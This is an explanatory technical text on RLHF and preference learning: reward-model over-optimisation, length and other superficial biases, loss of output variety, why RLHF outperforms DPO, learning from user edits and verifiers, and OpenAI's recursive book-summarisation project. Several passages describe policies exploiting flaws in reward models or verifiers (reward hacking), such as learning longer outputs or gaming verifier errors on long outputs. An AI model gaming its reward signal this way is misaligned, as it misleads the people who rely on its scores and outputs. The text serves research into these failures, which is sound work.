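Researchers can also collect new comparisons of the current policy's outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay constant and that distances add up from one round to the next. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds then adds β·d·log k to the gain. In the example, reaching d = 4.5 in two rounds instead of one would raise the gain from 0.90 to 1.52. The assumptions must fail at some point, because they imply that more rounds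 would always help. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists other remedies, including estimating how uncertain each score is and merging several models.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train directly on comparisons. When GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

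### More comparisons and more accurate judges

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as choosing the best of many options whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. They proved that the expected gain is at most

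σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because two things can run out. M comparisons give information about at most 2M responses, and a small K prevents the policy from concentrating on the best of them. It follows that the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Extra comparisons also bring rapidly diminishing returns. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound by only about 10%.

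To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. The results clearly support diminishing returns but are weaker evidence for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and have not yet tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

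A reward model can be more accurate on existing comparisons and still be worse for training a policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. Some judges named the better of two stories immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes provided the labels for training the judges and later rated the policies. On pairs of stories written by people, the reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But policies trained with the judges that answered immediately reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings.

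In one experiment, training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. A policy optimised against the trained judge rose to a rating of 803, then fell to 501. At the same point in training, a policy optimised against the untrained judge had a rating of 542. The two kinds of judge differed both in how they were trained and in whether they reasoned, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself was harmful. A limited follow-up with a different rating model was inconclusive.

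A reward model can do well on a fixed test and still fail during optimisation because the policy keeps producing new kinds of output. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from a BC policy, but on 62% of pairs from the RLHF policy. However, the labellers' agreement with one another fell by a similar amount, from 71% to 60%. The RLHF summaries may have been harder to tell apart, so the drop in the reward model's agreement with labellers is not evidence on its own that the policy had exploited the reward model.

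### Length bias

A longer summary can hold more information, so people who compare summaries of different lengths may favour the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices can then learn to reward length itself. Stiennon and colleagues found this bias when they looked at edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Their appendix gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 66.0% and 76.2%. It shows no such gap for edits that lengthened a summary, which the reward model preferred 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%.

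The RLHF policies learned to write longer summaries, which accounts for part of their advantage. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length by fitting a statistical model of labellers' choices that included both the policy and the difference in length. Length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF and BC policies. After correcting for length, labellers would still have preferred the RLHF summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time, around 5 percentage points less than without the correction.

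Wu and colleagues tried to prevent length bias when collecting comparisons for their book summaries by asking labellers to choose the summary that made better use of its own length. Length had no significant effect on judged quality in the resulting data. Correcting for length during training seems less effective. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

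Reward models can also pick up superficial features other than length. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. Their larger model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in about 42% of cases.

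### Loss of variety

The KL penalty helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, but only if the reference policy is itself varied. Wu and colleagues tried starting each new round of reinforcement learning from the previous RLHF policy and using that policy as the reference. The summaries became less varied, and at some point the model strongly favoured ones that began "[X] reflects". From then on, they started each round from the latest supervised policy and used it as the reference.

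Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, systematically measured the loss of variety and how well each method generalises to new inputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on the Reddit summarisation data, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They measured variety in three ways: counting distinct word sequences, with a correction for length; comparing numerical representations of the outputs' meanings; and checking how often sentences from different outputs contradict or imply one another.

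RLHF summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and overall meaning than BC summaries, but about as likely to contradict each other. Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries across posts, taking one summary for each of the 500 posts. The RLHF summaries were again more alike in wording and overall meaning, though by a much smaller margin. This suggests that the RLHF policy had developed habits that appeared whatever the post was about.

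Best-of-16 used a reward model but did not train the policy further, and its outputs were at least as varied across posts as BC's on the same two measures. The reward model alone therefore cannot explain the loss of variety across posts.

Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the policy closer to the more varied BC policy. The summaries got worse, and those for a given post became less varied. This may mean that PPO was not finding the policy that maximises the penalised reward.

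The evidence is less clear for longer outputs. In early experiments with models that follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful differences in variety, but they suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, were unsuitable. They suggest that BC may be better when a task needs many different outputs, such as writing stories or generating candidates for best-of-n.

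## Why judging can be easier to learn than writing

RLHF trains a reward model on human comparisons and uses it to train the policy, while DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly. The reward model cannot add information about what people want, because everything it learns about their choices comes from the comparisons, and scoring new samples only applies what it has learned. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which says that processing data cannot create information. Yet RLHF usually produces better policies than DPO. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for this and favoured the explanation that, on some tasks, learning to judge well is easier than learning to write well.

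### When both routes lead to the same policy

The DPO loss comes from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ). Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because Z(x) is the same for every output to a given input, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting this reward into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

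−E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ) ].

The policy now also serves as a reward model. In the earlier example with three summaries and β = 1, the optimal policy had probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, compared with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for BC. The logarithms of the ratios of the optimal policy's probabilities to BC's are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are one point apart, as are the original scores of 0, 1 and 2.

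Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions both routes end at the same policy. Their simplest theorem leaves out π₀ and gives the policy a bonus for its entropy H(π) instead. Let Π be the set of policies that training can reach and R the set of available reward models. Every policy defines a reward, r_π(x, y) = log π(y | x), and R(Π) is the set of all such rewards. The theorem is:

if R = R(Π), then π_RLHF = π_ML.

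Here π_ML is the policy that makes people's choices most probable when log π(y | x) serves as the score. π_RLHF is the policy that maximises E[ r̂(x, y) ] + H(π), where r̂ is the reward model that makes the same choices most probable. The two policies are equal because both fits search the same set of functions and so find the same one, which means r̂ = log π_ML. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy is proportional to exp(r̂), which is π_ML. With the KL penalty restored, a second theorem shows that RLHF gives the same policy as DPO, provided that Π contains the policies that would be optimal if there were no limit on what the network could represent.

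A similar result connects SPIN, which contrasts each demonstration with a fresh sample from the policy, to BC. If the loss is simply the difference between the two log-probabilities, the average update is

∇ log π(y_demo | x) − E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ],

with the average taken over the policy's own samples. The second term is always zero, because probabilities must add up to 1 and any increase for some outputs is a decrease for others. Only the BC update remains.

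### A controlled comparison

In practice a reward model usually starts as a copy of the policy, so the theorems' conditions seem to roughly hold. Swamy and colleagues therefore tested whether RLHF keeps its advantage when everything else is equal. They used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit data and Pythia, a family of small open models. At each size, the policies and the reward model started from the same BC checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. Offline and on-policy training used the DPO loss with the same settings and differed only in their training pairs. Offline training used the human comparisons. For on-policy training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became the pair. To save computation, the researchers drew these samples only once, at the start, so there was a single large round of on-policy training.

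GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| BC | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| On-policy DPO, starting from BC | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| On-policy DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

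With the same number of training steps, on-policy training from the BC checkpoint beat offline DPO by about 6 percentage points at both sizes. The reward model could also improve a policy that had already learned from the same comparisons through DPO. A single evaluation on 600 posts has a sampling error of about 2 points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the main gap is larger than that and appears at both sizes. On-policy training also did better on the objective both methods were meant to optimise, so the gap isn't just a result of how GPT-4o judges outputs.

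*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several other studies in which collecting new pairs from the updated model in each round gave much better results than DPO on fixed pairs. The size of the gap may depend on the model. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, an on-policy method beat offline DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters but only 6.7 at 14 billion. Part of the larger gap arose because some of the smaller models trained offline had degenerated and gave unparseable verdicts.

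### Explanations that fall short

The most obvious explanation is that feedback on the policy's own samples is more useful than feedback on other texts. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* concludes this. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model trained on the same existing comparisons, so it isn't clear what the policy could learn from the new samples. Their objection is theoretical, and they ran no experiment that rules the explanation out.

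A second explanation is that the KL penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, but DPO trains only on the texts in its dataset. DPO therefore cannot stop the policy from drifting towards outputs that appear in none of the pairs. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But in earlier work, adding a penalty computed from the policy's samples did not completely close the gap, and some methods with no reference policy perform well. Their own experiments also used the same form of regularisation for both routes.

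On-policy samples might instead make the optimisation easier, even if they carry no new information. Similarly, filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it quicker to solve, although the original squares already determine the answer. If this were the reason, more samples should help. The researchers nearly tripled the training set by having the policy summarise additional posts and the reward model rank the results. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

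Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different policies. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the BC policy wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. With this dataset, offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, and a further round of on-policy training raised this to 65.2%, nearly as large a gain as before. However, the lead of on-policy training that started from BC fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. The researchers expected this, since that run amounted to relabelling samples from the BC policy with a reward model instead of GPT-4o.

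The last of these explanations is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar texts. Experiments support this but do not show why it happens. Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model, which reads a whole summary and outputs one number, with the reward implied by a DPO policy, which is a sum over tokens. On held-out human comparisons, where guessing would give a likelihood of 0.5, the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model reached 0.593 and the DPO policy 0.526. A policy trained without π₀ reached 0.567. The three ranked in the same order when the researchers used them for best-of-n with a large enough n. But the reward model was already better on familiar data, despite having the same starting point and the same comparisons, and this advantage still needed an explanation.

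### A simple judge and a complicated writer

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues kept depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. Many problems in computer science have this gap. Solving a Sudoku, for example, takes much longer than checking a completed grid.

In a language model, the gap arises because the policy has to choose one token at a time. Suppose a speech has ten slots, each for a fact or a joke, and audiences like any speech with exactly five facts. A judge only has to count the facts. A writer that produces all the acceptable speeches equally often has to make the next slot a fact with probability

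(5 − facts so far) / (slots left),

which is 2/6 after three facts in four slots and 4/6 after only one. The writer's rule follows from the judge's, but it is more complicated because it has to take account of what can still happen.

The general version, for the objective with the entropy bonus, uses the quantity

Q(x, y₁…yₜ) = log Σ exp( r(x, y) ),

where the sum runs over every output that begins with the tokens y₁ to yₜ. The probability of a next token is exp(Q) with that token added, divided by exp(Q) without it. Learning the policy therefore means learning a sum over every possible continuation, while learning the reward means learning only r. DPO has to learn the more complicated function, even though its loss looks like that of a reward model.

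This alone does not explain the experiments, because the reward model and the policy were networks of the same size and could represent equally rich sets of functions. If the number of comparisons needed depended only on how many functions a network could represent, both would need equally many. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. Many experiments suggest that this is true, though researchers disagree about why.

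If both assumptions hold, fitting the reward model finds a simple judge, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that judge. RLHF therefore searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple judge, whereas DPO has to search all policies. A third theorem makes this exact. If R_sim is a set of simple reward models, and the available policies include the optimal one for each of them, then RLHF with R_sim gives the same policy as maximum likelihood restricted to those optimal policies. RLHF needs less data because of this restriction, and the researchers know of no other practical way to impose it.

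The account is also compatible with the data-processing inequality. RLHF has no extra information about people's preferences, but it assumes that people's real criteria are simpler than the policy. If the criteria were as complicated as the policy, this assumption would not help.

### What happens when the gap disappears

If the hypothesis is right, on-policy training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

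The first experiment used two-word summaries. Writing so few tokens takes little planning, and for a single token the reward and the policy are almost the same function. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs and reference summaries, and also judged the results. Offline DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and a further round of on-policy training raised it to only 23.2%. On full-length summaries, the on-policy round had added almost 10 points.

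In the other test, they made judging harder by replacing the preferences with the subsequence version of ROUGE. A judge would have to know the hidden reference summary to score a summary exactly, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and on-policy training left the score at 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still some room to improve.

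Both results are what the hypothesis predicts, but each has another possible cause. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and 25 two-word summaries sampled at that temperature may be nearly identical, which would leave the reward model few differences to rank. In the ROUGE test, no reward model had access to the references, so the rankings may have been poor, and training on poor rankings would fail under almost any theory of why RLHF works.

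If judging is simple, a small reward model should do it nearly as well as a large one. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. The smallest chose about as well as the largest, even among summaries written by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy. Using a larger policy, however, improved the results.

Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are less prone to over-optimisation. The two findings are compatible, because best-of-25 sampling stays close to the distribution it samples from, with a KL divergence of at most 2.3. A small judge may be good enough for choosing among 25 samples and still fail when a policy trains against it for longer.

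A small judge cannot handle every task. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained to evaluate its own answers had limited success, and using it as the reward model brought no improvement. The main experiments paired a policy of this size with a 32-billion-parameter judge. Checking a mathematical answer without a reference solution can require much of the skill needed to find it, so the advantage of a small judge on Reddit summaries may not extend to mathematics.

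The hypothesis also predicts that DPO would eventually catch up if given enough comparisons. When the researchers varied the number of comparisons, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, so either the full dataset is still far too small or something else contributes. All the experiments used short summaries of Reddit posts, and a language model did the judging. A judge of whole novels would have to know what happens in the book, which might make its task nearly as hard as the writer's. The experiments compare two ways of using preferences, and they do not show that comparisons teach more than demonstrations, because every policy trained on comparisons had already gone through BC on human summaries.

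### Demonstrations and preferences from the same edits

When a user corrects a model's draft, the correction can serve as a demonstration or as a preference. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed three ways to learn from such corrections. Behavioural cloning (BC) treats the edited text as a demonstration, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats it as preferred to the draft. The third method learns to predict how much a user would change a given draft, then uses reinforcement learning to minimise the predicted amount of editing.

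For each method, they derived a number of edits n that is enough to come within ε of the best KL-penalised policy. Leaving out constants and the allowance for bad luck, the results are:

BC: n = log|Π| / ε², with a remaining error of about (1 − γ) · D

DPO: n = C · log|Π| / (β² s² ε²)

learned cost: n = ( log|Π| + K² · d · log|F| ) / ε²

|Π| is again the number of available policies. In the first line, γ is the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the best possible response, and D is the distance between the original policy and the best one. If D is 0.5 and users reach the best response 90% of the time, the remaining error is around 0.05. If they reach it only 30% of the time, it is around 0.35, and collecting more edits does not reduce it, because BC is imitating texts that are themselves only partly corrected.

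DPO has no such remaining error, because a partial correction still shows which direction is better. Its error bound depends on C and s. C is large when the edits cover too little of what the policies might write, and s is the slope of σ at the largest difference in scores that the policies allow. For the learned cost, K² measures how far the best policy is from the drafts that users saw, |F| is the number of candidate cost functions, and d measures how complicated those functions are.

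BC is therefore the best choice when users fix nearly everything, and DPO is best when they only partly improve drafts but the data cover the alternatives well. Learning a cost is most efficient when neither condition holds, the drafts sometimes come close to the best responses, and the cost is a simple function. This last case resembles the argument about simple judges, but the bound still includes log|Π|, so a simple cost function does not remove the difficulty of learning a policy. All three formulas give a sufficient number of edits, and a method may need far fewer.

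The researchers tested BC and DPO on summaries and emails, with a language model playing a user who had hidden preferences about style. A "strong" user edited drafts to satisfy all these preferences, while a "weak" user edited them to satisfy only a random subset. The table shows how much the strong user later had to edit each policy's outputs, as a fraction of their length, so lower is better.

| Policy | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
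|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| BC | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BC and DPO losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, BC on summaries depended heavily on the quality of the edits. Training on the strong user's edits nearly halved later editing, while training on the weak user's edits barely reduced it. DPO's advantage with weak edits is less certain, because BC's results with them on summaries varied widely between runs, and BC was marginally ahead when a different model played the user at test time. DPO policies also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, even after tuning. Misra and colleagues did not test the learned cost, because the version they analysed is hard to implement. The clearest result on summaries is that combining the two losses worked much better than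 using either alone, which suggests that the same edits are useful both as demonstrations and as preferences.

### Learning with and without a verifier

Demonstrations can be a poor source of information even when checking an answer is no easier than finding it. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion for reasoning problems in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They compared a learner that receives n correct solutions from an expert with one that receives n of the original model's own attempts, each with a reward. An attempt earns nothing until it reaches the right answer, then one point for every token left in a budget of H tokens, so faster solutions earn more.

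They measured how far each learner falls short of the best policy that stays close to the original model:

without rewards: at least of order H / √n

with rewards: at most of order H · log|R| / (c · n)

The first result holds in the worst case for every method that only imitates. If H and n are both 10,000 and we ignore constants and the other factors, imitation falls short by 100 points and learning from rewards by 1. The proof builds on Foster and colleagues' result for demonstrators who vary.

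The difference depends on two conditions. First, solutions must vary a lot in how much reward they earn; differences in wording count only if they affect the reward. A demonstration shows one expert's solution but not whether a faster one exists, so imitators also learn the slow ones. Second, at least a fraction c of the original model's attempts must beat its own average by a certain margin. If the model never writes anything clearly better than usual, training on rewards has no better attempts to reinforce. A small set of possible reward functions R also helps, but the proof does not require R to be smaller than the set of policies.

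Setlur and colleagues then compared BC with best-of-n on mathematics problems, using Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each BC demonstration was a random number of wrong solutions followed by the right one. For best-of-n, they trained a verifier on labelled attempts to judge which answers were correct. Best-of-n used tokens about eight times as efficiently as BC and training data six times as efficiently. However, BC did better on problems where the solutions varied little in reward, because copying loses less reward on these problems while the verifier still makes mistakes.

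In a separate experiment, GPT-2 models had to produce a hidden sequence. Reinforcement learning almost matched the expert up to a fairly large token budget, then fell behind, probably because the verifier became less accurate on long outputs and the policy exploited its errors.

Human-written summaries seem to meet the first condition, since the Reddit ones vary widely in quality. But people's comparisons of summaries are much noisier than the labels for the mathematics problems, which were all correct because a program could check the answers. A verifier trained on these comparisons starts with errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

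## Summarising whole novels

Wu and colleagues' labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to summarise it. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of short texts, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books. The researchers therefore designed the training so that nobody had to read a whole book. They meant the project as a test of scalable oversight, the problem of training models on tasks too long or specialised for people to evaluate easily.

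### A tree of summaries

The policies were versions of GPT-3 that could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, at paragraph breaks where possible, and the policy summarised each passage. The algorithm then joined 10 to 13 consecutive summaries into a new text for the policy to summarise, and so on until one summary remained. The training books were mostly fiction and averaged over 100,000 words, which gives a tree of roughly this shape:

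| Level | What the policy summarises | Longest summary allowed | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarise in isolation, so the policy also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit. The context had room for at least ten alongside a 600-token passage. Wu and colleagues also tried including the preceding text itself, but this worked less well because the context was too short to hold enough of it. They used a single policy for every level because all the tasks had the same form, and this worked better than training separate models for levels 0 and 1.

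Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes how the policy summarised *Romeo and Juliet*. The play has 25,433 words, about a quarter of the length of a typical training book, so it needs only three levels of summary. The policy wrote 72 passage summaries totalling 5,809 words, condensed these into 7 summaries totalling 692 words, and then condensed those into a single summary of 116 words, about 1/220 of the play's length. A reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can look for the same event in the 7 summaries, then in the 72, and finally in the original scene.

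### Training on one summary at a time

To collect a label, Wu and colleagues ran their best current model on a book and picked one node, or text to summarise, from the resulting tree. A labeller read that text, then either wrote a summary of it or chose between two that the policy had written. Above level 0, the text consisted of the model's own summaries, and labellers judged the new summary against those without looking at the book. The instructions listed coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria. Higher in the tree, the criteria also included abstraction, which meant describing larger arcs and themes instead of listing events.

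BC on the demonstrations came first. The researchers then ran repeated rounds of RLHF, each time collecting new comparisons of the best policy's outputs.

Wu and colleagues also trained in stages, from the bottom of the tree up. At first they used only summaries of each book's opening passages. Once those looked reasonable, they added the level-1 summary that combines them and called this group of 11 to 14 nodes the first subtree. They trained on nodes from the whole tree only later. This order saved labelling time, because judging a summary of summaries is pointless while its inputs are still poor. They had no formal rule for when to move on and did so when the model seemed good enough.

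Each label applied to a single node, so the researchers treated each node as a separate RL episode, and no reward passed between nodes. The reward for a passage summary depended only on how well it summarised the passage, not on the quality of the final book summary. Suppose a passage in a detective novel briefly mentions a muddy glove. A summary of the passage can leave out the glove and still score well, even if the glove is later used to convict the murderer. The policy then cannot recover this detail in higher-level summaries, and it receives no penalty for the omission.

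Rewarding passage summaries for the quality of the final summary would have required a reliable judgement of the whole book, which the design was meant to avoid. It would also have given the policy no direct indication of which of about 200 passage summaries had made the final summary better or worse.

BC policies perform poorly when they have to continue text unlike their training data, and the tree creates a similar problem between levels. The policy learns to combine passage summaries that an earlier model wrote, but after training it writes different ones, so its inputs at level 1 differ from those it trained on. The mismatch grows at each higher level and towards the end of the book, where more of the input comes from the model. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift.

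Their RL procedure only partly reduced the problem. In an episode sequence on the full tree, the policy summarised a group of neighbouring texts and then combined its own summaries of them, which gave it practice with its own outputs. But if those texts were themselves summaries, an older model had written them in advance. The researchers did not measure how much harm the shift did. Further training on passages generally improved ratings at level 1, however, so the benefit of better inputs seems to have outweighed any harm from unfamiliar ones.

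### The test on 40 books

Wu and colleagues ran the final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. GPT-3's pretraining data did not contain them, so the model could not have memorised their plots. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated each other's and the models' from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better.

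The researchers compared BC on the full tree, RL on the full tree and RL on the first subtree, at both 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each policy wrote three summaries of every book, with the text cut at different random places each time. Changing the cuts alone changed the summaries considerably.

The RL policies got significantly higher ratings than the BC policy at 175 billion parameters, with a smaller gain at 6 billion. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. OpenAI's project announcement, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), describes a 6 as similar to the average human-written summary. The best model's average rating was far below 6.

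The published examples show roughly what the ratings mean. For each rating from 2 to 6, the researchers randomly chose a book for which a 175-billion-parameter RL policy had written a summary with that rating. They printed that summary beside the best human summary of the book and a random BC summary of it.

| Book | Best human summary | RL summary | BC summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
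| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| *Big Summer* | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

*In an Instant* is about a girl called Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In the RL summary, her best friend Mo dies instead, then later attends a wedding. For *Dear Edward*, about the only survivor of a plane crash, the RL summary follows the boy from the crash to his return to the site years later. The BC summary repeats the same sentence about his fame over and over. The BC examples were sampled at temperature 0, which makes such loops more likely. The books were chosen by RL rating, so the table cannot show the average gap between the methods.

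In the full-book test, the RL policies learned from significantly more human data than the BC policies, a serious confound that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The RL policies had both demonstrations and comparisons, while the BC policies had only demonstrations, so RL's advantage on whole books could come from the extra labels. The researchers matched the number of labels only in a separate experiment on single passages. However, they chose each BC policy's temperature by its results on the test books, which favoured BC.

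Wu and colleagues also ran their policies on BookSum, a public collection of books with reference summaries. Their best RL policy scored 43.2 out of 100 on the single-word version of ROUGE, against 39.5 for an 11-billion-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on BookSum's summaries. T5 learned by imitation, but it was a different and much smaller model, so this result adds little to the comparison between BC and RL.

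### Learning from the openings of books

The first subtree covers roughly 6,000 to 8,000 tokens, about the first twentieth of a typical training book. Yet RL on this part alone produced whole-book summaries about as good as those from RL on the full tree. The two policies also gave similar results when Wu and colleagues had a question-answering model answer questions about books and film scripts using only the summaries one level below the final one. Its answers scored 21.6 on ROUGE-L with summaries from the first-subtree policy and 21.0 with those from the full-tree policy.

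This training never covered a book's ending or the top two levels of a tree. The policy could still handle them, probably because combining summaries from chapter thirty is much like combining summaries from chapter one. This makes the method easy to extend to longer books, which don't require longer labels. The result does not show that RL generalises up the tree better than BC, because Wu and colleagues did not test a BC policy trained on the first subtree alone.

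The last 175-billion-parameter full-tree policy was noticeably worse than the one before it, although the researchers had expected training on the full tree to help. They saw the drop before the final evaluation but still included the policy in the results, and they used the earlier policy for their other tests.

They considered several causes. Computing costs had limited how much they could tune the largest models' settings. The labels were also less reliable higher in the tree, because labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training on higher levels too early would therefore have given the policy a noisier signal.

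The choice of nodes for RL may also have contributed to the problem. Only about a third of the RL tasks were passages from the book, although passages make up around nine-tenths of the nodes in a real tree. The best full-tree policy did seem to have traded some quality at the lower levels for gains higher up. But the last policy was rated worse at every level, which such a trade would not explain.

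Neither the BC model nor the reward model had become significantly worse at the lower levels by the usual measures, so Wu and colleagues suspected the RL stage. They could not rule out a bug or bad luck in one training run. The 175-billion-parameter policies were too expensive to train many times, so the comparison between first-subtree and full-tree training depends on very few runs.

### What the summaries got wrong

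Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single level, because errors from every level end up in the final text. If each of four levels garbles a given plot point 10% of the time, the point will be garbled in the final summary 34% of the time.

Labellers most often complained that the model confused characters. It credited one person's actions to another, got relationships wrong, and sometimes called the protagonist by a minor character's name or even the author's. It also had trouble identifying what was central to a story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much space to the early part of the book, and muddled flashbacks and scene changes.

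Some of these errors come from the tree structure itself. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks a character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. The policy was given only the passage, and its summary described a marriage proposal. Mysteries are also difficult, because an early detail may turn out to matter only hundreds of pages later. Wu and colleagues also describe love or resentment that builds through many small moments. Each moment may be too slight to include in a passage summary, so the theme is lost even if every summary is good.

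More training on the same tree would not obviously solve this. The researchers suggested letting a model choose how to divide the task, or letting labellers and models go back to the original text when a summary is confusing. They also thought they should have started with shorter passages, because their reward models worked less well on 600-token passages than Stiennon and colleagues' had on Reddit posts.

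The model's summaries also included details it had learned in pretraining. One test book, *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, is a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, and a summary of it included characters who appear only in those novels. When the researchers changed many names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort in its summary.

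### Whole books in one prompt

Wu and colleagues noted that a single model could in principle summarise a book directly, but would need a very large context window. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 now accept about a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as the GPT-3 models in the book project. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, estimate that *The Count of Monte Cristo* is about 600,000 tokens long. Benchmarks have changed accordingly. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), for example, gives models novels of up to 114,000 tokens and asks for summaries that answer particular questions.

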